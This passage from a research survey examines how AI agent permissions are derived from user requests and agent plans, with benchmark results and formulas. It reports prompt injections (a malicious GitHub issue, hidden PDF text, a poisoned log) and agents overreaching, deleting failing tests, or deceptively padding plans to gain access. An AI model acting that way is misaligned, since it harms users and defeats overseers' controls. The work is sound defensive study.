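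Human reviewers agreed with 193 of 200 sampled labels in FORTIS. Xu points out that the seven disagreements were mostly about whether one coarse tool or several fine ones granted less privilege. The vendors' tables have the same problem. ToolPrivBench avoided it by discarding scenarios in which the difference in privilege was unclear.

### Writing a policy without a menu

A terminal coding agent's permissions have to specify files and folders, few of which the user's request mentions, rather than select from a few dozen options. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested this case with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. A model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task,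 and programs check whether the task and an attack each succeed under the model's policy.

In this test, leading models often omitted permissions that some step of the work required and also granted access that was unused or sensitive. For example, if the job is to run a project's tests, the test program may need to write to a cache folder that the user has never heard of, so the model leaves the folder out. The same model might let the agent read the whole home directory as a precaution, exposing the user's passwords.

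Letting the models reason for longer didn't fix this. Each became more consistent in its own way of failing, with some granting too much and others too little. Yan and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in asking for everything at once, since the model has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. They split the job in two:

1. The model works through the task in advance, step by step, and lists all the access it might require.
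2. The model then goes through the list and checks whether the task gives a reason for each entry and whether the entry is sensitive.

This reduced successful attacks for every model tested. For models that tended to grant too little access, it also raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%. The split seems sensible because a missing cache folder and an exposed password file are different oversights that need different checks.

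Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the correct policy for a task in AuthBench may depend on which agent does it, because agents may solve the same task in different ways. A policy generator therefore has to predict how the particular agent will work as well as what the task requires.

### A small classifier for one company

Halil Burak Noyan tried a much simpler policy generator in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. It is a classifier built on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The classifier reads a task description and scores each of 15 permissions from 0 to 1. Software then grants each permission whose score passes a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions.

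The data consist of 600 tasks in six departments of a fictional company. A language model labeled the tasks using the company's written policy, and an independent expert's labels matched the model's almost perfectly. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had six examples in its instructions, and with a simple statistical method that used word frequencies.

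| Method | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Trained classifier | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

The small classifier is about as good as Haiku overall, but it errs more often by withholding a permission. Noyan prefers this for a security component, because an attacker can't use a permission the agent never received. However, about one task in five would stop or need someone's help.

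In the paper's main result, the system removes 84.4% of the exposure from giving every agent all 15 permissions, while department-wide ceilings remove only 27.9%. Noyan calculates exposure by counting a high-risk permission as 3, a medium-risk one as 2 and a low-risk one as 1, so all 15 add up to 31. The comparison is good evidence that department-wide permissions are much too broad for a single task.

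However, the 84.4% reduction also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. When Noyan combined the classifier with the department ceilings, the reduction rose from 84.2% to 84.4%, entirely because two permissions that tasks required were removed. The permissions that the classifier leaves in place are more informative. An average grant has a weight of 4.89, of which only 0.53 is surplus. The classifier therefore has a fairly small problem with over-grants but a serious one with under-grants.

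Noyan also tested three rules that each forbid a pair of permissions. One bars an agent that can read the database from making web requests, except in the data department, whose work requires both. The rules did not change the classifier's grants, because none contained a forbidden pair.

The rules did have an effect when Noyan assumed an attacker had bypassed the classifier, leaving the agent with every permission its department's ceiling allowed. They then cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in the data department. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The department's ceiling contained both, so the rule removed one before the work began. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission after the first, but hasn't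 tested this. PCAS does something similar with its record of past events.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for use in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should have an under-grant, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needs, should average at least 0.90 across the permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any of six threshold settings.

The under-grant results are less certain than they look because there were only 100 test tasks. Haiku's 11% is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 19%. The data has bigger limitations. The classifier was tested on the same six departments it was trained on, so it may have memorised what each department usually needs. All the tasks were legitimate. No agent carried them out, so each label reflects a policy reader's judgement of what the task would require and leaves out unexpected needs that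 come up during the work.

### Why one threshold cannot remove both errors

When a classifier makes too many over-grants, the obvious response is to raise its threshold. This is what happened when Noyan did so:

| Thresholds for high, medium and low risk | Classifier: surplus weight | Classifier: tasks with an under-grant | Haiku: surplus weight | Haiku: tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
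| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |

The surplus falls down the table while under-grants rise. To see why, let $s(p)$ be the score of permission $p$ and $N$ the set of permissions the task needs. If the software grants every permission with a score of at least $t$, it avoids both errors only when

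$$\max_{p \notin N} s(p) < t \leq \min_{p \in N} s(p)$$

A threshold can separate the necessary permissions from the unnecessary ones only if every necessary permission scores higher than every unnecessary one.

Take the failing build again, with invented scores. Suppose the fault turns out to be in a package from another repository:

| Permission | Score | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the build log | 0.95 | Yes |
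| Edit the code | 0.90 | Yes |
| Change the build settings | 0.60 | No |
| Read the package's repository | 0.35 | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system grants access to the build settings, which the task doesn't need, and withholds the package it does need. A threshold of 0.3 grants both, and 0.7 grants neither. The scores are reasonable guesses without the log, but only new information, such as the log itself, would rank the package above the build settings. Even if each task had a threshold that worked, a system with a single setting would need one that worked for every task.

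A threshold can still express which error matters more. Suppose $q$ is the true probability that the task needs a permission, and that an over-grant costs $c_o$ and an under-grant $c_u$. Granting has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c_o$ and withholding has one of $q\,c_u$, so it is better to grant when

$$q > \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_u}$$

A threshold of 0.7 for high-risk permissions implies that an over-grant is a little more than twice as bad as an under-grant. This ratio is rough because a model's scores may not be true probabilities and one missing permission can make all the others useless. The harm from an under-grant also depends on the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied from model to model.

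Reducing both errors together requires changing something other than the threshold. Noyan did this by using a fixed list of approved uses, instead of the classifier, to decide whether a task could send email outside the company. This raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and cut under-grants from 21% to 18%. The two-step method of Yan and colleagues works on the same principle. Training can also help, at least with the agent's own behaviour. Tu and Tu tested their model on 200 tasks of kinds they had left out of training. The trained model finished all 1,020 runs without excess privilege, compared with 689 before training, although these tasks followed the same general format as the training tasks.

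Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, takes the AuthBench result as evidence that an agent's authority can't be set as a single level. He also tested scores that add up several warning signs before an action. With published example settings, such a score allowed 56 of 63 actions it should have blocked, because one serious warning wasn't enough to reach the threshold. Blocking an action whenever any check failed worked much better on these cases. But on new cases written by another company's model, even that rule allowed 35 of 79 bad actions, because none of its checks could detect what was wrong with them. A permission generator can likewise miss a file the agent will need if nothing in its input hints at it.

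### What would settle the dispute

The results so far are fairly consistent. Models can pick permissions accurately from a short list when the request is clear, but they do much worse when the request is vague or when they have to name the files themselves. Nobody knows how much real work is of each kind. Xu notes that there is no public record of which operations deployed agents perform, and Noyan's tasks come from a fictional company.

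A convincing test would start with records of real agent work, including the request, the information available to the policy generator at the time, and every operation the agent performed. These records would also need labels showing which permissions were necessary, because an agent may use a permission it doesn't need. One way to get these labels, described in *Aletheia* (2026), is to run a coding task with all the requested permissions, run it again with one removed, and check whether the result still passes its tests. The agent's instructions stay the same, so only the access changes.

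This method can mislabel interchangeable permissions as unnecessary. An agent that holds both BigQuery scopes can finish the task if either one is removed, but not if both are. The labels should therefore list every minimal grant, and scoring should accept any of them. Each task would also need several runs, because an agent may take a different route each time.

Researchers would then have to agree on what to measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. If the generator leaves out a needed permission in 21% of tasks, an agent that does fifty tasks a day would stop about ten times a day to ask for one, often enough to risk approval fatigue. At 2% it would stop about once a day. The most useful test would measure the rate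 of missing permissions in an organisation whose tasks the generator has never seen, because a company installing one would start in that position.

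## When the plan is incomplete or mistaken

A policy generator can work perfectly and still produce the wrong grant if the request or plan behind it is wrong. This can happen without any dishonesty, because users leave things out and agents misjudge jobs they haven't looked at yet. Researchers disagree about whether the grant should change while the agent is working. CapScope freezes it before the agent opens a file, while Progent revises it as the agent reads.

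The effect of a mistaken plan depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a user asks the GitHub assistant to fix a failing build, and the permissions derived from its plan let it read the build log and edit the code in that repository.

### Four honest mistakes about one build

The request may be vague. Suppose two branches of the repository are failing, and the user writes only "fix the build". A grant that covers both branches probably allows more than the user intended. If the generator grants access to only one branch and picks the wrong one, the enforcer will let the assistant rewrite the branch that the user wanted left alone.

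In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents handle vague instructions. They took 69 routine operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the description fitted several candidates, that fell to 8.6%. Vagueness about the action was less damaging, and hints that a mistake would affect shared or production systems barely changed how often agents acted. Overall, agents overstepped in 27–46% of runs, depending on the model and the program running it. The agents worked without confirmation prompts, and two of the three models were small, so these are not rates for the best current agents.

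If the plan doesn't name a target, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in 38–45% of runs, but DeepSeek-v4 did so in under 2%. Stating the limits in the prompt may also help. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, compared with a rate of 17.1% when it didn't. This is a reason to show the agent its permissions as well as enforce them.

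A clear request can still misstate what the user wants. Deleting a failing test satisfies "Make the tests pass", but the user wanted working code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) classes this deletion as a reckless shortcut outside the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. The derived grant allows the deletion because the tests are in the repository. Making the tests read-only would prevent it, but would also stop the agent from fixing a test that is wrong.

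The plan may also omit a step that the assistant could discover only by exploring. For example, the assistant reads the log and finds that the fault is in a package from another repository. The grant doesn't cover that repository, so the enforcer doesn't let the assistant read it.

Finally, the plan may be wrong about what a tool does. The assistant plans to clear only this repository's build cache, but the tool clears a cache that the whole company shares. The generator looks up the tool's permission and grants it, and every other team's builds slow down. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded their scope most often on systems like this. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure tasks, compared with at most 38% on other tasks.

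Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an effect contract, which lists the data it may read, where it may send that data, and what it may change. Somebody would have to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside company without changing its name or arguments.

Of these mistakes, only the missing package reliably causes a refusal. The enforcer allows the assistant to delete the test and clear the cache, so letting it request more permissions would not prevent either mistake. Preventing them requires a narrower grant or a better question at the start. The main reason to make grants revisable is therefore that some needs are discovered only during the work.

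Most security tests rarely require an agent to change its plan during a task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. On the other 91, a defence that holds the agent to its first plan will seem to barely reduce task completion. This makes the AgentDojo results for Progent and Sapien less reassuring, although Sapien's researchers also tested it on the longer Toolathlon tasks.

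### Working around a refusal

When the enforcer blocks the assistant from reading the package, the assistant can stop, which is safe but leaves the build broken. It can ask for more access, which takes up someone's time and, if it happens often, leads to approval fatigue. Or it can look for another plan within the grant, such as reverting to an earlier version of the package by editing a line in its own repository. That might work, or it might bring back a bug that the newer version fixed.

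*Permission Denied* introduced Boundary-Bench in August 2026, and its results give an idea of how much such detours hinder agents. The researchers ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks under three policies. One had no restrictions, and another only removed administrator rights. The strictest also made most folders read-only and limited internet access to 205 approved domains. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which appeared as ordinary system errors.

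Under the strictest policy, every model's success rate fell, by between 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had by far the largest increase, while Claude Sonnet 5's cost rose by only 21%.

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the policy made seven tasks impossible. Six of them required writing to a protected folder, and one needed a file from a blocked website. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 could still be done, in 32 cases by writing a new solution themselves. Averaged over all 12 models, the results on those 82 tasks were:

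| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights alone accounts for most of the drop. The agents also rarely gave up, and instead kept going until they ran out of time or produced something that failed the checks.

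Almost all the damage occurred on the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the cost per task was about 2.6 times as high. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell by only two points. A restriction therefore does little damage when the standard solution still works, and an organisation can check whether it does before any agent runs by replaying known solutions under the policy.

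The researchers also ran one model 100 times under the strictest policy on each of two tasks, and read all 200 records. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because of workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code when the agent couldn't install it. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

These figures were measured under a general company policy that agents had to discover by being blocked. A grant derived from the plan would fit the task more closely, and an enforcer can explain its refusals, as Conseca does. Agents might then waste less effort, but Boundary-Bench didn't test this.

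### Alice, Bob and the difference between choosing and enlarging

An agent can act on some of what it learns during a task without a new permission. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send a report to the contact at a partner company without naming that person, and a trusted directory lists Alice as the contact. The agent can send Alice the report because the user has already authorised sending it to whoever the contact is, and the directory is a suitable place to find out.

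The agent then opens a document that contains a request to copy in Bob. The request may be sincere, and Bob may have a good reason to want the report. But looking up Alice only selects a member of $R$, the set of recipients the user has allowed, while adding Bob replaces $R$ with $R \cup \{\text{Bob}\}$. A document has no authority to enlarge the grant in this way, so the user, or someone the user has put in charge of such decisions, has to agree.

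Limiting what a source can reply doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent asks whether a draft is approved for release and may accept only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the company, so it must come from a source that has the right to make that decision.

For the failing build, the wording of the grant determines which case applies. If the grant covers "this repository and the packages it depends on", the assistant may read the package identified in the log. If it covers this repository alone, the same log line only gives the assistant a reason to ask for permission. A generator can avoid many interruptions by leaving blanks that can be filled in from later evidence. Sapien's deferred holes extend this approach, while Progent's updates require approval for anything that enlarges the policy.

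Users also change their minds during a task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, built a system that records what the user has authorised, what the agent has found out, and which conclusions depend on which facts. In their example, an agent is booking flights for passengers A and B, with a user-set limit of $100 per ticket. The user then moves B to another day, when the fare is $120. The system cancels B's earlier flight choice and keeps everything the user approved for A. The agent has found the new fare, but the user hasn't authorised paying it, so the system asks only whether the user will raise B's limit by $20. The system doesn't let users override the airline's own rules.

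The researchers tested this on 164 simulated customer-service tasks with three models. Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 75 of the 492 runs without the system, and in 8 with it. In a separate set of cases with changing permissions, each method could ask the user up to four questions. Reusing old approvals completed 25% of the cases safely, as did discarding all approvals and starting again, while keeping the unaffected approvals completed 92%. The researchers designed these cases to test whether a method could keep unaffected approvals, and developers have to specify the dependencies for every tool by hand. Still, starting again failed mostly because it used up its questions on things the user had already settled.

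### Exploring first and acting later

The assistant could have avoided the surprise by reading before it committed to a plan. Zhou and Zhang call this staged authorisation. Choosing a plan often takes less access than carrying it out, so the user first authorises limited exploration. The agent uses what it finds to look for a plan that needs no further access, and asks separately for anything more. In the build example, the assistant would get read access to the log, the code and the packages, and request write access once it knew where the fault was, as in the simulation by Parkinson and colleagues.

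*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs with agents, already works much like this. Agents can read logs and documentation without approval, which keeps diagnosis fast. They can also edit files in the user's project folders. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because they could otherwise edit the file that sets their own permissions. They always need approval to submit a job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

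The weakness of staged authorisation is that reading can do harm too. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one task, the agent had to draft a follow-up email using a contact record. Although no attacker was involved, some agents also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

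The more capable models crossed a boundary in 43–61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early. They rarely needed to, since at least one run completed the task within bounds on 86% of the tasks analysed. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. Making agents plan before executing reduced the overreach, but far fewer runs then finished the task within bounds.

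Exploration therefore needs limits too. Read access to one repository and its listed packages is enough to diagnose a build, so the assistant has no reason to look through the user's other 48 repositories. Exploring can also prevent the repair, since the Rule of Two may bar the assistant from writing the fix once it has read a private package. Parkinson and colleagues point out that starting a new session doesn't help if that session has to read the same material again, though it could work from a cleaned-up version of what the assistant learned.

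### ActGov: correcting the rules between tasks

Another option is to find the missing permissions before the agent starts real work. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, published in September, do this with records of harmless tasks. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. A language model drafts rules from the descriptions of the tools.
2. The researchers compare the rules with records of harmless tasks. If a rule blocks a step that one of these tasks needed, it is too strict, and the model revises it.
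3. Records of successful attacks show where the rules are too loose. This evidence can only remove or restrict permissions, never add them.
4. A solver searches for any situation in which the rules would allow something that a fixed safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules again.
5. Administrators review the result and freeze it.

A record of an earlier build repair might show that a rule limiting the agent to one repository blocks it from reading the packages it needs. The rules stay fixed while the agent works, but a model still fills in a few facts about each call, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email. Ordinary code then applies the rules.

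Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks all require the agent to replan. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
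| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov with rules from the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The task-completion columns cover runs without an attack. Progent does slightly better than ActGov on AgentDojo, where agents can plan nearly everything in advance, and far worse on AgentDyn. The ability to revise grants doesn't by itself explain these results, because Progent can revise its policy during a task and ActGov can't. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's decline to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for a larger set of tools, and revising a policy helps little if the revisions are poor.

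ActGov's rules for AgentDojo let the agent finish only a tenth of the tasks on AgentDyn (bottom row), so rules learned from examples can transfer poorly to other tasks. The main results may also overstate ActGov's performance, because Zhang and colleagues split task-attack pairs between training and testing, so the same user task could appear in both. Like policy mining, ActGov needs past tasks similar to the next one. Its advantage is that a person can review every change without holding up an unfinished task.

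### Buying one item twice

Even a grant that nobody revises has to take account of what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates the purchase to two sub-agents and lets each of them buy one. If $n_i$ is the number of items that sub-agent $i$ buys, each check enforces $n_i \leq 1$, but the user's limit was

$$\sum_i n_i \leq 1$$

Both sub-agents stay within their own limits, and the user ends up with two items.

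A single agent can make the same mistake by retrying. It sends an order, the connection times out, and it orders again. If the first order went through, the user has bought two, even though each order was within the limit when the agent sent it.

The usual remedy is a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the one permitted item before ordering it. The system checks and records the reservation in one indivisible step, so two sub-agents can't both claim the item. Each order also carries an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. Parkinson and colleagues similarly make an agent and its sub-agents share one budget.

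For decades, ordinary software has used identifiers to recognize retries, but its retries are exact copies of the failed request. After a timeout, an agent may instead try another shop or split the order, and the identifier then no longer matches. Cancelling the grant blocks further attempts but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Until the shop confirms what happened, the system must choose between releasing the reservation, which risks a second purchase, and keeping it, which may block a purchase the user still needs.

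### What would settle whether grants should change

A fair test would give agents the same tasks and the same starting grants, and vary only whether and how they can get more permissions. One group would have to work within the original grant. Another could ask a person for more, and a third would explore first and then request permission to act. Zhou and Zhang add that such a benchmark should accept any authorised plan, deliberately introduce timeouts and changed instructions, and count dangerous permissions that went unused. Real people would have to answer the requests, because Progent's tests approved every expansion automatically and Wang and colleagues' tests used a simulated user.

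A rough calculation shows what to measure. Let $m$ be the share of requests for more access that someone ought to refuse, and $a$ the share of those that people approve anyway. Let $v$ be the value of finishing a task, $h$ the harm from a wrong approval, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the task would otherwise stop, and people approve all the legitimate requests, letting the agent ask is worthwhile when

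$$(1-m)\,v > c + m\,a\,h$$

In Anthropic's study, testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, if one request in a hundred should be refused and asking is almost no burden, letting the agent ask for more permissions is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong approval is less than about 115 times the benefit of a finished task. Reading one more package would normally fall below that limit, but deleting a production database would not. It may therefore make sense to let read permissions expand while keeping permissions for anything irreversible fixed.

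It is still unknown how often real tasks need a permission that nobody could have predicted. Replanning is necessary in 6% of AgentDojo's tasks and all of AgentDyn's, but the benchmarks' designers chose those tasks, so these rates may not hold for real tasks.

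## When the plan is deceptive or hijacked

The mistakes in the failing build were all honest, but a plan can also be wrong because an attacker wrote part of it or because the agent overstated its needs to get more access. MiniScope and similar systems compute a grant from whatever plan the agent submits, so the agent supplies the evidence for its own permissions. Researchers disagree about whether that evidence should count. The agent usually has more information than anyone else about the steps ahead, and without it the policy generator has to guess. But if the generator relies on what the agent says, a false statement gets the agent real access. Tiffany and colleagues isolate Sapien's generator from everything the agent reads, and write that a policy under an adversary's control is no better than no policy.

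### Rewritten, padded and truthful plans

A hijacked agent's plan changes because of something it has read. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the agent initially planned to list the open issues. After it read the malicious one, its plan also included reading the private repositories and opening a pull request. Software that recomputed the agent's permissions from this new plan would have granted exactly those the leak required. Freezing the plan before the agent reads any issue prevents this, but then the agent can't respond to a legitimate surprise, such as the package in another repository.

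A model can produce a padded plan, one that lists more than the task needs, without any deceit. In the FORTIS benchmark, which involves no attacker, Li and colleagues found that models often respond to a request about several targets by using a tool that reaches all resources, when they could have used a narrow tool several times. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the role because it didn't match the request.

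An agent could also pad its plan on purpose, to keep permissions for some aim of its own. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In March, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. The catalogue covers only known cases, so it can't show how common this behavior is, and its counts don't show how many agents lied to get a permission. The cases are still a reason not to assume that an agent's account of itself is true.

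Most designers have made roughly that assumption. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Six have no stated threat model. Ten of the other 15 are designed for an agent that is well-meaning but liable to hallucinate or fall for a prompt injection. The survey's list of adversaries does not include an agent that misleads the permission system for its own purposes, so deliberate padding is largely untested.

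In the remaining case, the plan is accurate when the agent submits it, but the agent later uses its permissions for something else, either because of an injection or by its own choice. Inspecting the plan beforehand would not reveal this misuse.

### What each agent gets on GitHub

The GitHub assistant's two limits still apply here. No agent may delete a repository, and no session may combine public issues, private code and the ability to write. The first two agents below have to summarise the issues in the game repository, and the third has to repair its build.

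| Agent | Grant from its plan | Grant from the user's request | Grant from its plan, under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked by an issue, with a revised plan to read private code and open a pull request | Everything the leak needs | Read the game's issues | Private code or write access, but not both |
| Pads its plan with edit access to every public repository | Issues, plus all the edit access | Read the game's issues | Issues, plus all the edit access |
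| Submits a truthful plan for the repair, then adds a back door | Read the log and edit the game's code | Much the same | Read the log and edit the game's code |

Putting the request-derived grants under the ceiling changes none of them, because they are already inside it.

Limiting permissions by the request works much better against the first two agents than limiting them by the plan. The ceiling stops the hijacked agent from publishing anything, although the agent may still read private code, as it did in the simulation by Parkinson and colleagues. The ceiling doesn't stop the padded plan, which stays within both limits.

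That advantage shrinks when the request is vague. A request to "look after my repositories" might lead an honest generator to grant the same edit access that the second agent tried to get by padding.

### Misuse inside a correct grant

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents that run jobs on supercomputers, calls an agent hijacked when something it reads makes it act outside its task, even though the user's account and the agent's tools permit each action. In its example, an agent is debugging a failed job in project A for a user who also belongs to project B. A poisoned log leads the agent to read project B's files. The operating system may record only permitted activity by that user, because none of its settings express the limits of the debugging task.

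A grant derived from the task would fix that example, since diagnosing a job in project A requires nothing from project B. It wouldn't help if the log contained instructions to damage the project A files that the agent had to edit anyway.

This limit applies to every way of deriving permissions, and it follows from the definition of a sufficient grant. The task can succeed only if

$$T \subseteq A(F)$$

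so if a harmful act uses an operation $h$ that belongs to $T$, then $h$ belongs to $A(F)$ as well. That is why no sufficient grant could stop the back door in the build repair, whether it came from the request, the plan or an administrator.

Describing operations in more detail can separate some of these cases. If the fault is in the build settings, permission to edit only those settings rules out a back door in the login code. But if the repair and the back door belong in the same file, they differ only in what the agent writes there, and permissions rarely describe that. Most of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to stop were of this kind.

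*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent can't misuse a credential the system never issued, however it reasons or tries to evade controls, so the protection should hold as agents become more capable. This is true of the permissions a generator withholds, but a more capable agent can probably do more damage with the permissions it is granted. Protecting against that damage requires checking the work itself, through tests, a security scan or a person who reads the change before it goes live.

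### A plan as a request

The main way to handle deceptive plans is to assume that agents may lie and treat each plan as a request that something else has to authorise. Parkinson and colleagues take this approach in their elastic scheme. They treat the planner as potentially adversarial, along with everything in its context, including task input, retrieved content and tool descriptions. Their stated guarantees have to hold whatever the model does.

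One simple version intersects the plan with the request, just as other designs intersect a grant with a ceiling. Let $A_{\text{plan}}$ be the operations the plan asks for, $A_{\text{request}}$ those the user's request authorises, and $C$ those under the ceiling. The agent can then perform

$$E = A_{\text{plan}} \cap A_{\text{request}} \cap C$$

and whatever it puts in its plan,

$$E \subseteq A_{\text{request}} \cap C$$

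An honest plan can still narrow the agent's permissions. If the request would permit any operation on the inbox but the agent plans only to search it, the agent gets only search. A dishonest agent can list every operation it knows and get everything the request allows, but nothing more.

The cost falls on honest agents that discover a need the request didn't cover, because they have to stop and ask.

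The rule also requires the system to distinguish the user's words from other text, which is difficult when agents delegate. Anthropic explains that, inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anything the main agent asks for therefore looks fully authorised. Claude Code checks the instruction at handover, while the classifier can still detect that the idea came from an agent rather than the user.

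### IntentCap: four sources, each with its own fields

IntentCap, a prototype that Zheng and colleagues described in September 2026, applies the rule to each part of an action separately. It is based on the premise that no single source contains all the information needed to grant a permission. The user names a goal and perhaps a destination, but not the steps. A tool's documentation lists the values the tool accepts but doesn't cover what the user wants done. Yet in an ordinary agent, any of these sources can influence any decision.

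In their example, a user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets, and create one GitHub issue in a named repository, `org/proj`. IntentCap divides the information among four sources:

| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | Goal, selected objects, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions, such as a skill | The procedure | Extract, save, report |
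| Tool schemas | The callable interface and which credential applies | How to call the issue tool |
| The runtime environment, such as tool results and files | Observed values | The numbers in the tables |

Each source may fill only its own fields. Numbers for the spreadsheets and text for the issue may come from the PDFs, but the choice of repository may not. A skill can't widen an approval, and a tool's description can't authorise a destination.

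The system then works as follows:

1. A labeller marks each input according to where it arrived. The user's messages count as intent and tool results as runtime environment. If the origin is unclear, as with a document the user has pasted in, the prototype doesn't let the text fill any field that confers authority.
2. A component called the intent issuer reads the user's selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals. Together these set the most the agent can have.
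3. A language model proposes leases. Each lease covers a specific operation on a specific object, with its arguments, a budget and an expiry. The model may choose a subset of what the user authorised or ask for less time, but it can't add a destination.
4. A fixed checker, which contains no language model, verifies that every field came from its owner and that the lease is no wider than the user's intent. For the repository, it needs a pointer to the place in the user's message where `org/proj` appears.
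5. If everything passes, the action goes ahead and uses up the lease. The lease for creating an issue expires after one issue. An agent that delegates part of the work can pass on only a narrower lease.

Suppose one of the PDFs contains hidden text telling the agent to create the issue in `attacker/repo`. The model may follow it and propose a lease for that repository. The checker refuses the proposal because it cannot cite any mention of `attacker/repo` in the user's message. A list of permitted tools would have allowed the call, because creating an issue is part of the task. The same check catches the error if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

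In this design, even a completely dishonest proposal from the model cannot widen the permissions granted. Only the labeller, the intent issuer, the checker and the enforcement software have to be trustworthy.

The hidden text can still do harm, in another case of misuse within a correct grant. Content from the PDFs is allowed in the body of the issue, so the hidden text could put false figures there, and the issue would go to the right repository with the user's authority.

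### How much IntentCap's results show

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and the checker accepted none of the unsafe ones. In a separate test of usefulness, the leases also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions, and 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks against the correct answers passed.

They then merged the four sources into one trusted context, which is roughly how an ordinary agent treats them. The checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. Merging only two sources produced false acceptance rates of 43–50%, depending on the pair.

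A checker that can't tell sources apart can't detect a violation that consists of the wrong source filling a field, so the 94% is less surprising than it looks. The figure does show that most of the attacks in these benchmarks are of that kind, but not how often the full system would fail against someone trying to beat it.

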